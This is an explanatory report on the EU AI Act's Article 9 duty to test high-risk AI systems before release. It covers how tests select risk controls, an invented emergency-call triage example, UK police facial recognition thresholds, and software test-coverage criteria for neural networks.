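# Testing high-risk AI systems before release to choose risk controls: what makes a test procedure adequate

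## High-risk AI systems and the legal duty to test them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and places few or no obligations on most systems. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups, and companies and public bodies may release them only if the systems meet a list of requirements. Article 9 of the Act adds a duty to manage risk. As part of that duty, the provider (the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name) must test the system before release. The first purpose of the test under the Act is to identify the measures that would best reduce the system's risks. The Act leaves largely open how the test should be run.

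### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, one of which is its area of use. Annex III lists sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a legal analysis of the draft law, mentions software that filters job applications and risk assessment tools for law enforcement authorities. Under certain conditions, a system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgment before release.

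An AI system can also be high-risk under the Act because of its role in a regulated product. Annex I lists EU laws on such products, including medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or is itself the product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. An AI component that stops an infusion pump when it detects a dangerous dose would plausibly qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that only makes the pump more convenient to operate now doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone.

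The same testing rule therefore has to cover very different harms. A faulty pump component can injure a patient, and a faulty screening program denies people a fair chance at a job, often without their knowledge.

### Hazard, risk, risk control and residual risk

The 2021 draft of the AI Act left most of its risk terms undefined, so Schuett took definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to covering safety in technical standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under the Act, harm includes damage to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A risk control is any measure that reduces a risk (the Act's term is "risk management measure"), and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

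Suppose a screening program has learned to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment history. That pattern is the hazard. The harm is that qualified people, many of them parents returning to work, lose a fair chance at a job, and the risk depends on how often this happens and how seriously it affects them. Retraining the program would be a risk control, and so would requiring a recruiter to reread every rejected application with a gap in it. The residual risk is the risk that the program and the recruiter together still wrongly turn away some of these people.

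Guide 51 further divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A control can act on any of these. Retraining makes the wrong score rarer, while the recruiter's second reading doesn't change the score but can limit the harm it causes. A test that measures only the program's scores would miss the effect of that second reading.

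ISO 31000, a common standard for company risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That definition would treat a provider's lost revenue the same way as an applicant's lost job. The AI Act concerns harm to people, so a definition based on the probability and severity of harm suits it better.

### The order of preference among controls

Under the current text of Article 9(5), published online in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must control risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks that design cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give information to deployers, the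 people or bodies that use the system under their own authority, and train them where appropriate.

Schuett likens this to the three-step method of Guide 51, which starts with inherently safe design, then adds guards and protective devices, and then gives users information. His example is a language model that produces toxic text. The provider could fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce less such text. If that is not enough, a safety filter can screen the output. The provider then gives users information about the model and, where appropriate, training.

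The ranking affects what a provider has to compare in testing. A provider who wants to rely on a warning in the manual should be able to show that no feasible design change would have dealt with the risk, and for many AI systems only a test of the changed design can show that. How hard the provider must look for such a change is less clear. Article 9(5) limits design measures to what is technically feasible and does not mention cost. However, Article 9(4) allows for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, which gives providers some room to argue that a feasible change was disproportionate.

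Two further provisions narrow the search. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. A provider therefore need not test remedies wholly outside its power, such as changing a hospital's staffing levels. When choosing controls, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. For example, an on-screen warning that works for a radiologist may not help a temporary clerk.

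On Schuett's reading of Article 9, the provider assesses the risk, adds controls, assesses the residual risk and repeats these steps until the residual risk is acceptable. If no combination of controls makes it acceptable, the provider must stop development and deployment. Article 9 does not state this last rule explicitly, but Schuett treats it as a logical consequence of the process.

### The three aims of testing

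Under Article 9(6), providers must test their systems "for the purpose of identifying the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Testing must also ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose (the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions) and comply with the other requirements for high-risk systems. These aims require different kinds of test.

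The phrase "most appropriate" makes little sense unless the provider compares at least two controls. A single run of the finished system that yields a pass rate doesn't show whether a filter would have reduced the risk more than retraining did. Schuett describes the aim of testing more modestly. In his language-model example, the provider runs a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for abusive language) to understand the risk better, which helps it choose controls. Understanding the risk is surely part of the job, but a provider can understand a risk very well and still not know which of two controls works better against it, so the wording seems to demand more than Schuett's example supplies. The legislators also added the words "and targeted" to the draft, which points towards measures fitted to particular risks.

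Testing for consistent performance means checking one system across the conditions in which it will be used. AI systems often perform worse when those conditions differ from their training data, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Schuett expects testing to help providers detect when this problem is particularly likely.

The provisions differ on whether they cover misuse. The aim of consistent performance applies only to the intended purpose, but Article 9(2) also requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which would include these, yet Article 9(2)(d) ties the controls to the risks of intended use alone. The better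 reading is probably that tests for choosing controls must cover foreseeable misuse, since a provider can hardly judge the residual risk acceptable while ignoring part of it.

Compliance is, on paper, the broadest aim of testing. The requirements include documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But Schuett points out that testing makes sense only for the technical ones, because there is no obvious metric for whether a provider has kept its records. Even the technical requirements are vague. For instance, a system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy". A test can measure the level of accuracy, but deciding whether it is appropriate takes judgment, which comparison with benchmarks can inform.

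In 2022, the Czech government proposed deleting the choice of controls from the list of aims. It held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments and was then working out its position on the Act. Under the proposal, testing under Article 9 would have served only for verification. A provider could have chosen its controls by any method and then shown that the resulting system performs and complies. The adopted Act kept the aim and lists it first. A provider that tests only the final version of its system, with the controls already settled, has therefore not done all the testing the law requires.

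### When to test, against what, and by whom

Article 9(8) lets providers test "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", but they must test before they place the system on the market or put it into service. Schuett takes "as appropriate" to mean that providers otherwise decide when and how often to test. He contrasts testing with the risk management process, which runs through the system's entire life. He considers two rounds of that process the bare minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

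Providers should start testing early if the results are to help them choose controls. Article 9(5) puts design measures first, and these are easiest to change before the design is settled. A provider that runs its only test a week before release will have little more than filters, warnings and training for deployers left to choose from.

The same paragraph requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". A metric is a quantity or criterion the provider uses to assess the system, such as the share of qualified applicants that a screening program rejects. A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark expressed as a probability or rate, such as a limit of one rejection per hundred qualified applicants. Schuett thought it impossible to say in general which metrics or thresholds a provider should use, because the choice depends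 so much on context and no best practices existed yet.

The 2021 draft referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics. Schuett took this to mean that providers should treat metrics as provisional, because those that had worked in the past might turn out to be unsuitable. The adopted text uses "prior defined" instead, so the provider must set the metric and the threshold before the test. A provider that finds its program wrongly rejects three applicants in a hundred therefore can't then decide that three was acceptable all along. The provider can still set a lenient threshold at the outset.

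The draft did not specify who should do the testing. Since the duties of Article 9 fall on providers, Schuett concludes that the provider is responsible for the testing but may hire others to carry it out. The adopted paragraphs on testing do not specify who should do it either.

### No yardstick for the procedure as a whole

The testing rules in Article 9(6) to (8) do not apply the word "adequate" to test procedures. The word describes design and development, and mitigation and control measures, in Article 9(5). The testing rules require the controls identified through testing to be the most appropriate ones, and the metrics and thresholds to be appropriate to the intended purpose. They do not address how to choose test cases, how many are enough, or how the provider should run and report the test.

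The Commission's 2021 proposal came closer to setting a general standard. It required testing procedures to be "suitable to achieve the intended purpose" and added that they need not go beyond what was necessary for that purpose. The French and Czech presidencies of the Council both proposed replacing this sentence with a reference to testing in real-world conditions. The adopted Act follows them, and Article 9(7) provides only that testing procedures may include such testing under Article 60.

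Schuett thought the sentence added little because it restated the principle of proportionality, under which a measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires. He is probably right about the upper limit, because that principle applies in EU law whether or not Article 9 repeats it. But the lower limit, set by the word "suitable", would have let an authority assess a whole procedure, including a badly chosen set of test cases. Under the adopted text, the authority has to argue from the aims in Article 9(6). For example, it could object that a procedure unable to distinguish between two controls cannot have served to identify the most appropriate one, however careful its metrics. That argument seems sound, but it takes more steps, and a provider can dispute each of them.

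Schuett published his analysis before the text was final and accepted that later changes might make it outdated, though he did not expect Article 9 to change much. His forecast was fairly accurate for the testing rules. His commentary no longer fits the law mainly where the final text dropped the suitability sentence and changed the wording to "prior defined".

### When the duty begins to apply

As of December 2026, the duty to test does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the requirements because technical standards and guidance were late and the appointment of national authorities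 was slow.

Sources differ on when the legislators adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Official Journal's dates are the ones to use because it publishes the binding text of EU law.

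The amendment did not change the wording of Article 9. Its list of changes goes from Article 6 to Article 10, and the European Commission's edition marks no new or amended passages in Article 9. The amendment did change the article's scope. For some regulated products, the Commission may now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own law gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a screening program that a company releases in the autumn of 2027 and never significantly redesigns could stay outside the testing duty indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

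The EU is developing a comparable duty for machinery. The amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 9. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer whose AI component stops a press when a hand comes too close should therefore face some version of the testing duty under that regulation, though the Commission has not yet written it. Civil aviation has a looser arrangement, in which the authorities that make rules for AI safety components must take the Act's requirements "into account".

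To learn what counts as an acceptable test, providers will turn to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A published standard has no special legal force at first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews its substance and, if satisfied, has the reference published in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

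Only one standard has come that far. EN 18286 deals with quality management, that is, with how a provider organises its work. The European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, by the account of Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, and 

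## How a test selects a risk control

The first aim of testing in Article 9(6) is to identify the most appropriate risk control. A test can do this only if the provider would choose different controls depending on the result. A test that meets this condition is a selecting test.

A provider can check in advance whether a test could change its choice of risk control by writing down the possible results and what it would do after each. Suppose a screening program marks down job applicants with gaps in their employment history, and the provider has already decided that a recruiter will reread every rejected application with a gap. The provider then runs the program on several thousand old applications and finds that it wrongly rejects 3% of the qualified applicants. The recruiter would still reread the same applications if the figure were 1% or 6%, so the test has measured the program's error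 rate but has not selected a control. To select one, the provider would have had to test the original program, a retrained version, and the original program plus a recruiter on the same applications, and be willing to adopt whichever did best.

### Tests with other purposes

The other two aims in Article 9(6), consistent performance and compliance, have little to do with choosing a control. If a system fails a performance test, the provider knows that something must change but usually not what. A compliance test gives an authority or an auditor evidence that the system meets a requirement, and the provider can produce that evidence without comparing alternative controls.

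A verification test checks a control that the provider has already chosen. For instance, engineers may check whether a toxicity filter still blocks abusive text once they have built it into the product. If it doesn't, they must repair or replace the filter, and the test gives them no information about which replacement would work.

The same test cases can serve several purposes, depending on what the provider does with the results. A performance test becomes a selecting test if the provider has candidate controls ready and records enough detail about each error to see which control would have prevented it. If the provider's managers have already settled on one control, a test comparing it with two others is a verification test, because the results will not affect the choice.

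### The order of work in draft standard prEN 18228

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for this part of the Act. Their May 2026 draft, prEN 18228 *AI Risk Management*, covers risk evaluation in clause 7, testing in clause 8 and risk control in clause 9. Clause 8 has sections on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. Clause 9 begins with the hierarchy of controls, followed by the implementation and verification of controls (section 9.2) and the evaluation of residual risk (section 9.3).

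This order fits the first aim of Article 9(6). The provider judges the risk, tests the system, chooses controls, verifies them and then judges the remaining risk, so it has the test results before it chooses. However, the provider need not follow the clauses strictly in order, because the draft's introduction describes risk management as continuous and iterative. A provider will often return to testing after a control works less well than expected.

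The draft's definitions also support the reading that a test can be used to choose a risk control. The draft defines testing as activities that "facilitate discovery and evaluation of properties of test items", and verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Verification therefore requires someone to have already specified what the control should achieve, whereas a provider can run a test to discover which control is worth specifying. The draft also defines a test plan as a written document that describes the test objectives, meaning the reasons for testing. The plan belongs in the provider's risk management file. A provider that gives its objective as "to choose between a lower threshold and human review" has committed in writing to using the test to select a control, and an auditor can later read that commitment.

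The draft accepts evidence other than tests for verifying a control, including inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews, so a second round of tests after the control is applied is not always necessary. If the control is to switch the system off in one hospital ward, someone can verify it by checking the configuration.

Inspection is unlikely to be enough for a control that changes the system's outputs, such as retraining. A second test also corrects a bias in the first. A provider that picks the best of several options on one set of cases has probably picked partly on luck, so the chosen option will tend to do somewhat worse on new cases. Two rounds of testing, with new cases in the second, therefore seem the sensible default. The provider would select a control in the first of the two rounds of risk management that Schuett treats as the minimum, and verify it in the second.

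The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels, so providers must choose these themselves before testing.

### An invented example: sorting emergency calls

In an invented example, a provider has built a triage system that listens to emergency calls and flags the urgent ones so that dispatchers answer them first. The provider tests it on recordings of 500 urgent and 9,500 non-urgent calls. Before the test, the provider set two acceptance criteria: the system may miss at most 4% of the urgent calls and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others.

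The system misses 40 urgent calls and flags 600 non-urgent ones as urgent. It passes the test for false alarms but fails the test for missed calls. So far the provider knows only that it needs a control against missed calls, and it considers three.

| Option | Urgent calls missed | Non-urgent calls wrongly flagged | Meets both criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 40 of 500 (8%) | 600 of 9,500 (6.3%) | No |
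| A: lower the alarm threshold | 15 of 500 (3%) | 1,900 of 9,500 (20%) | No |
| B: send uncertain calls to a dispatcher | 20 of 500 (4%) | 600 of 9,500 (6.3%) | Yes |
| C: withdraw the system from one caller group | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | At most 600, from fewer calls | Very likely |

The system gives every call an urgency score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Option A lowers that threshold. The provider can test this by recounting the stored scores against the new threshold, without replaying the recordings. Option A misses the fewest calls of any option that still covers every caller, but it is ruled out because it produces twice the permitted share of false alarms.

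Option B sends calls with middling scores to a dispatcher, who decides whether they are urgent. It passes if dispatchers catch as many urgent calls in a busy control room as they did in the test. But one more missed call in the test would have made it fail, and chance could account for a difference that small.

This exercise is a selecting test because the provider's choice depended on the results. If option A had wrongly flagged 900 calls instead of 1,900, it would have met both criteria and missed fewer urgent calls than option B. If option B had missed 30 urgent calls, the provider would have had to reject it.

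The case for option C appears only when the provider breaks the results down by caller group. Suppose people calling in a second language made 100 of the urgent calls, and the system missed 26 of those but only 14 of the 400 urgent calls from everyone else. The total of 40 misses doesn't show this difference. If the misses had been spread evenly, the group would have accounted for eight of them, and withdrawing the system from that group would have left 32 misses in 400 calls, which is still 8%.

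False alarms are unlikely to rule out option C. Even if all 600 came from the remaining callers, the false-alarm rate would stay within 10% as long as the excluded group made no more than 3,500 of the non-urgent calls.

Option C passes the test by a wider margin than option B, partly because it leaves some callers out of the count. Their calls go to a dispatcher without any help from the system, perhaps in order of arrival, and the test contains no figures for what happens to them. If dispatchers working alone miss more than 26 of this group's 100 urgent calls, these callers are worse off than they were with the faulty system. Across all 500 urgent calls, option C beats option B only if dispatchers miss fewer than six of the 100, so the provider should test the dispatchers' work on these calls before choosing option C. The provider would also need a way to recognise the group at the start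 of a call, and giving people a different service because of their language could itself be discriminatory.

The breakdown also matters for option B. Suppose the dispatchers' review halves the misses in both groups. Second-language callers would account for 13 of the remaining 20 misses, and their miss rate would be 13%, compared with less than 2% for everyone else. Option B would still pass because the provider set no criterion for groups. A provider that had seen this would probably think of a fourth option, retraining the system on more calls from second-language speakers. That is a design change, and under Article 9(5) the provider must look for such changes first.

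### Police facial recognition on the street

British police forces have faced a similar choice of threshold with facial recognition. The UK is outside the EU, so Article 9 does not bind them, but their tests are unusually well documented. The software scores how similar a face is to each stored photograph and reports a possible match if the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police are looking for.

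In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. About 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments in the summer of 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and 178,000 custody photographs of other people. Staff had logged every walk, so they could tell which matches were right.

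The laboratory ran the video at thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64. The software recognised volunteers in 94% of their walks past the cameras at 0.56, 85% at 0.60 and 79% at 0.64. Looser settings for detecting faces raised the rate at 0.60 to 89%. When the watchlist contained only other people's photographs, the software falsely matched volunteers in 1.15% of walks at 0.56, 0.25% at 0.60 and none at 0.64. These rates come from a very large watchlist. For a watchlist of 10,000 people, close to the size the Metropolitan Police had used, Mansfield estimated about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at 0.60.

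At 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White volunteers, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. At 0.60, it falsely matched only six or seven volunteers, depending on the detection settings. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that threshold, classed it as equitable, and recommended 0.6 or above where operationally possible. The result at 0.60 is rather weak evidence of equal treatment, because six or seven people are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference, and none of them was White. The evidence for 0.64 is better, because the software made no false matches at that threshold.

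The forces could follow the advice without changing anything because 0.60 was already the software's default. Computer Weekly reported that both reaffirmed their commitment to the technology. The Metropolitan Police has used a higher threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, and South Wales Police also uses 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. By Mansfield's figures, for every hundred times people on the watchlist walk past the camera, the software recognises them about six fewer times at 0.64 than at 0.60.

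Another force, Essex Police, chose a more drastic control and paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, as the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Police facial recognition in the national database

The threshold was much harder to settle for the Police National Database. After an event, police search its roughly 19 million custody photographs for a face from, say, a shop's security camera. They run around 25,000 such searches a month. The people at risk from a false match are those in the custody photographs, because the software can wrongly return one of them as a candidate and an officer may then treat that person as a suspect.

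The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the database's software, made by Cognitec, on images of the same volunteers. In 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in the database, the software with no threshold put the right person first 3,510 times, with almost identical results for every group. These searches alone would have shown no need for a risk control. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

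| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have hidden the gap between Black women and Black men. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and only 87% of the Black volunteers.

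Raising the threshold had a much greater drawback in real use than the table suggests. In the table, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine in ten false matches and loses fewer than two in a hundred correct ones. In December 2025 Wilding and Boffey reported, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered a higher threshold after the laboratory's findings first reached police chiefs in September 2024. The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to its documents, the share of searches producing possible matches had dropped from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500.

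Those figures probably overstate the loss to investigations. They count every search that returned a candidate, including searches in which all the candidates were wrong, so some of the missing "leads" were errors that the council wanted to remove. Still, the loss may well have been larger than the laboratory's table suggests, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and images from crime scenes often aren't. A blurred image of the right person may score well below 0.85. The laboratory noted that police might have to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. To choose well, police chiefs needed to know how many correct identifications the higher threshold lost on real images, and neither the laboratory's table nor the council's percentages provide that number.

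The Home Office and the council declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in force. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the rate of correct matches at over 99% at the setting that police use. If that figure comes from the laboratory's images, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, a range where the differences between groups are large.

Human review became the main protection once the lower threshold was back in place. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every candidate, and the police reissued their training and guidance on this. The laboratory had expressly excluded the effect of human review from its evaluation, so when police chiefs gave up the higher threshold, which had a measured effect on bias, they were relying on a control whose effect on bias nobody had measured.

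Later evidence raises doubts about the review. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, describes a police inspectorate report of November 2026. The report found that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. However, the council's documents mention no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. Possible matches have also remained common. In the year to March 2026, 74% of retrospective searches by UK police returned at least one, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the inspectors' findings.

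The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same images and found that the software made no errors of either kind for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. For example, at a threshold high enough to miss 5% of the people sought, the software found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. The new algorithm therefore still needs a well-chosen threshold, and tests on these images cannot establish whether an error-free range exists for poor footage. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026.

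Upgrading the old software was another candidate risk control. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that Cognitec had released newer versions than the one in the database. The laboratory's two evaluations did not include those versions, and a test can select only among the controls included in it.

A higher threshold would also have been easier to introduce before release, as part of the product. Police had been using this version of the search algorithm since 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women. By 2024, raising the threshold meant taking away leads that detectives had grown used to.

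### The objection that the choice rests on values

The council's reversal seems to support the objection that a test can describe the options for a risk control but never select one, if the choice depends on how people weigh benefits against risks. The laboratory's error rates were the same in October 2024 as in September. The council had learned how much the higher threshold reduced leads, and it decided that this loss outweighed the risk to people whom the software wrongly returns. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, would have weighed the two differently. He told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

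The objection is right that test results can't set the criteria. A provider needs some other justification for allowing 4% of calls to be missed rather than 2%. But this doesn't mean that testing leaves the choice of risk control open.

Some options are worse than others under any reasonable weighting of the aims. On the laboratory's images, the Idemia algorithm found every person and made no false matches, while the Cognitec software either missed people or made false matches at every threshold in the table. On those figures, which only the test could have provided, detectives who want leads and campaigners who want equal treatment would both pick Idemia.

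Where a real trade-off remains, a provider can make the value judgment before the test and then apply it to the results. In the triage example, someone must judge how many false alarms dispatchers can cope with. If that limit is set at 10%, option A fails, even though it misses few calls.

Even without agreed criteria, a test helps by measuring the trade-off between options. Compared with option B, option A catches five more urgent calls and raises 1,300 more false alarms, or 260 for each extra urgent call. People who disagree about how much safety is worth in general may find it easier to agree on whether catching one more urgent call is worth 260 false alarms. Police chiefs could not measure the trade-off for the higher threshold because they did not have the number of correct identifications lost. If they had set a minimum for correct identifications and a maximum gap between groups before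 raising the threshold, they could have reversed the decision only by showing that the higher threshold failed to meet one of these limits, or by openly changing the limit.

More than one option can meet criteria of this kind, as options B and C do. The ranking in Article 9(5) helps if one of the remaining options is a design change. Otherwise the provider needs a further rule, which it should write down before it sees the results. For emergency calls, a reasonable rule would be to choose the option that misses the fewest urgent calls among all callers, including any the system no longer serves.

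## Whether the tests cover the conditions of use

The comparison of controls in the emergency-call example holds only for calls like the 10,000 in the test. If none of those callers whispered or called from a moving car, the provider doesn't know which control works best for such calls, or whether any control works. The provider needs a rule for deciding when its test cases are complete enough.

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied rules for deciding whether a set of tests is adequate. Many of these rules are based on coverage, the share of a defined set that the tests exercise. Early work measured how much of a program's code the tests covered. For a trained AI system, coverage of the conditions of use is much more informative but harder to define.

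### Test adequacy in software engineering

Software engineers call a rule for when to stop testing a test adequacy criterion. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, noted that companies commonly stopped testing when the scheduled time ran out, or when all their test cases ran without an error. Neither rule depends on which test cases are used, so a tester can satisfy the second by choosing easy ones.

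Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, sought tests that would prove a program correct if it passed them. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain that a criterion for such tests must be reliable and valid. It is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests satisfying the criterion passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some set satisfying the criterion can reveal it. Passing one set would then prove the program correct, because any error would make it fail at least one set and, by reliability, all of them. But researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties, and they turned to practical approximations.

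Weyuker asked for less and listed properties that any reasonable criterion for test adequacy should have. Every program must have some finite set of tests that satisfies the criterion. The criterion must not always require testing every possible input. Adding tests to an adequate set must never make it inadequate, a property called monotonicity.

Weyuker's definition of adequacy doesn't require the program to pass the tests, because that requirement would contradict monotonicity. If it were included, a tester could take an adequate set and add an input on which the program fails. The larger set would be adequate by monotonicity but inadequate because of the failure. Adequacy is therefore a property of the tests, and a provider's system can fail half of an adequate set.

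### Coverage of written code

Suppose an infusion pump should stop if the flow rate is above a limit and either no nurse has confirmed the rate or the patient is a child. The programmer has typed "and" where the rule needs "or":

```
if rate > limit and unconfirmed and child:
    stop_pump()
```

Branch coverage requires the program to take every branch at least once during testing. Here that means it stops the pump in at least one test and leaves it running in at least one other. Aviation engineers use a stricter criterion for their most critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

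| Test | Rate above limit | Unconfirmed | Child | What the program does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stops | Stop |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Keeps running | Keep running |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Keeps running | Stop |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Keeps running | Stop |

Tests 1 and 2 cover both branches and the program passes them, so a tester who wants only branch coverage can stop there and miss the mistake. MC/DC requires all four tests, and tests 3 and 4 expose the mistake.

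Even MC/DC can miss a condition that the programmer forgot. If the code didn't mention children, the criterion would require the tester to vary only the rate and the confirmation. The tester would find the mistake only if they happened to use a child as the patient in the test with a high, confirmed rate.

### Why code coverage doesn't carry over to trained networks

The case for covering code rests on three premises:

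- Programmers write each part of a program to handle certain cases, so a part that no test has executed is an untested rule.
- A mistake in one part can cause a wrong result only when a test executes that part.
- The program handles inputs that take the same route through the code by the same rule, so a few of them can stand for the rest.

These premises hold reasonably well for the pump, but even there the claim about routes is only approximate. A program that divides by the rate minus 50 will fail at a rate of exactly 50, although a rate of 49 takes the same route.

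A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted to fit examples. No programmer wrote a separate rule for each kind of input, and nearly every input runs through the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. A test still reveals a mistake only if it executes the faulty part, but knowing this no longer helps the tester, because nearly every test executes all the code.

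Treating the neurons as the parts would not restore the argument, because the premise about routes would still fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) describes a preliminary exploration of the small regions into which structural coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, appeared throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. One correct answer in a region is therefore weak evidence that the network will handle the other inputs there correctly.

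### The rise and decline of neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues nevertheless proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The input that executed all of the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so testers could still improve neuron coverage after code coverage had reached its maximum. Pei and colleagues gave the example of a network that tells faces from cars but mistakes a face for a car whenever its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. Ordinary test photographs will rarely reveal this error, because few of them show a face with a red nose, such as a clown's.

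The testing tool DeepXplore altered images and other inputs both to activate more neurons and to make several similar networks disagree. A disagreement meant that at least one of the networks was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the inputs by hand. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, one driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. But because the tool also searched for disagreements, its success doesn't show that activating more neurons exposed the errors.

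Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether sets of tests with higher neuron coverage exposed more errors. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples, added a term that activated more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that read handwritten digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

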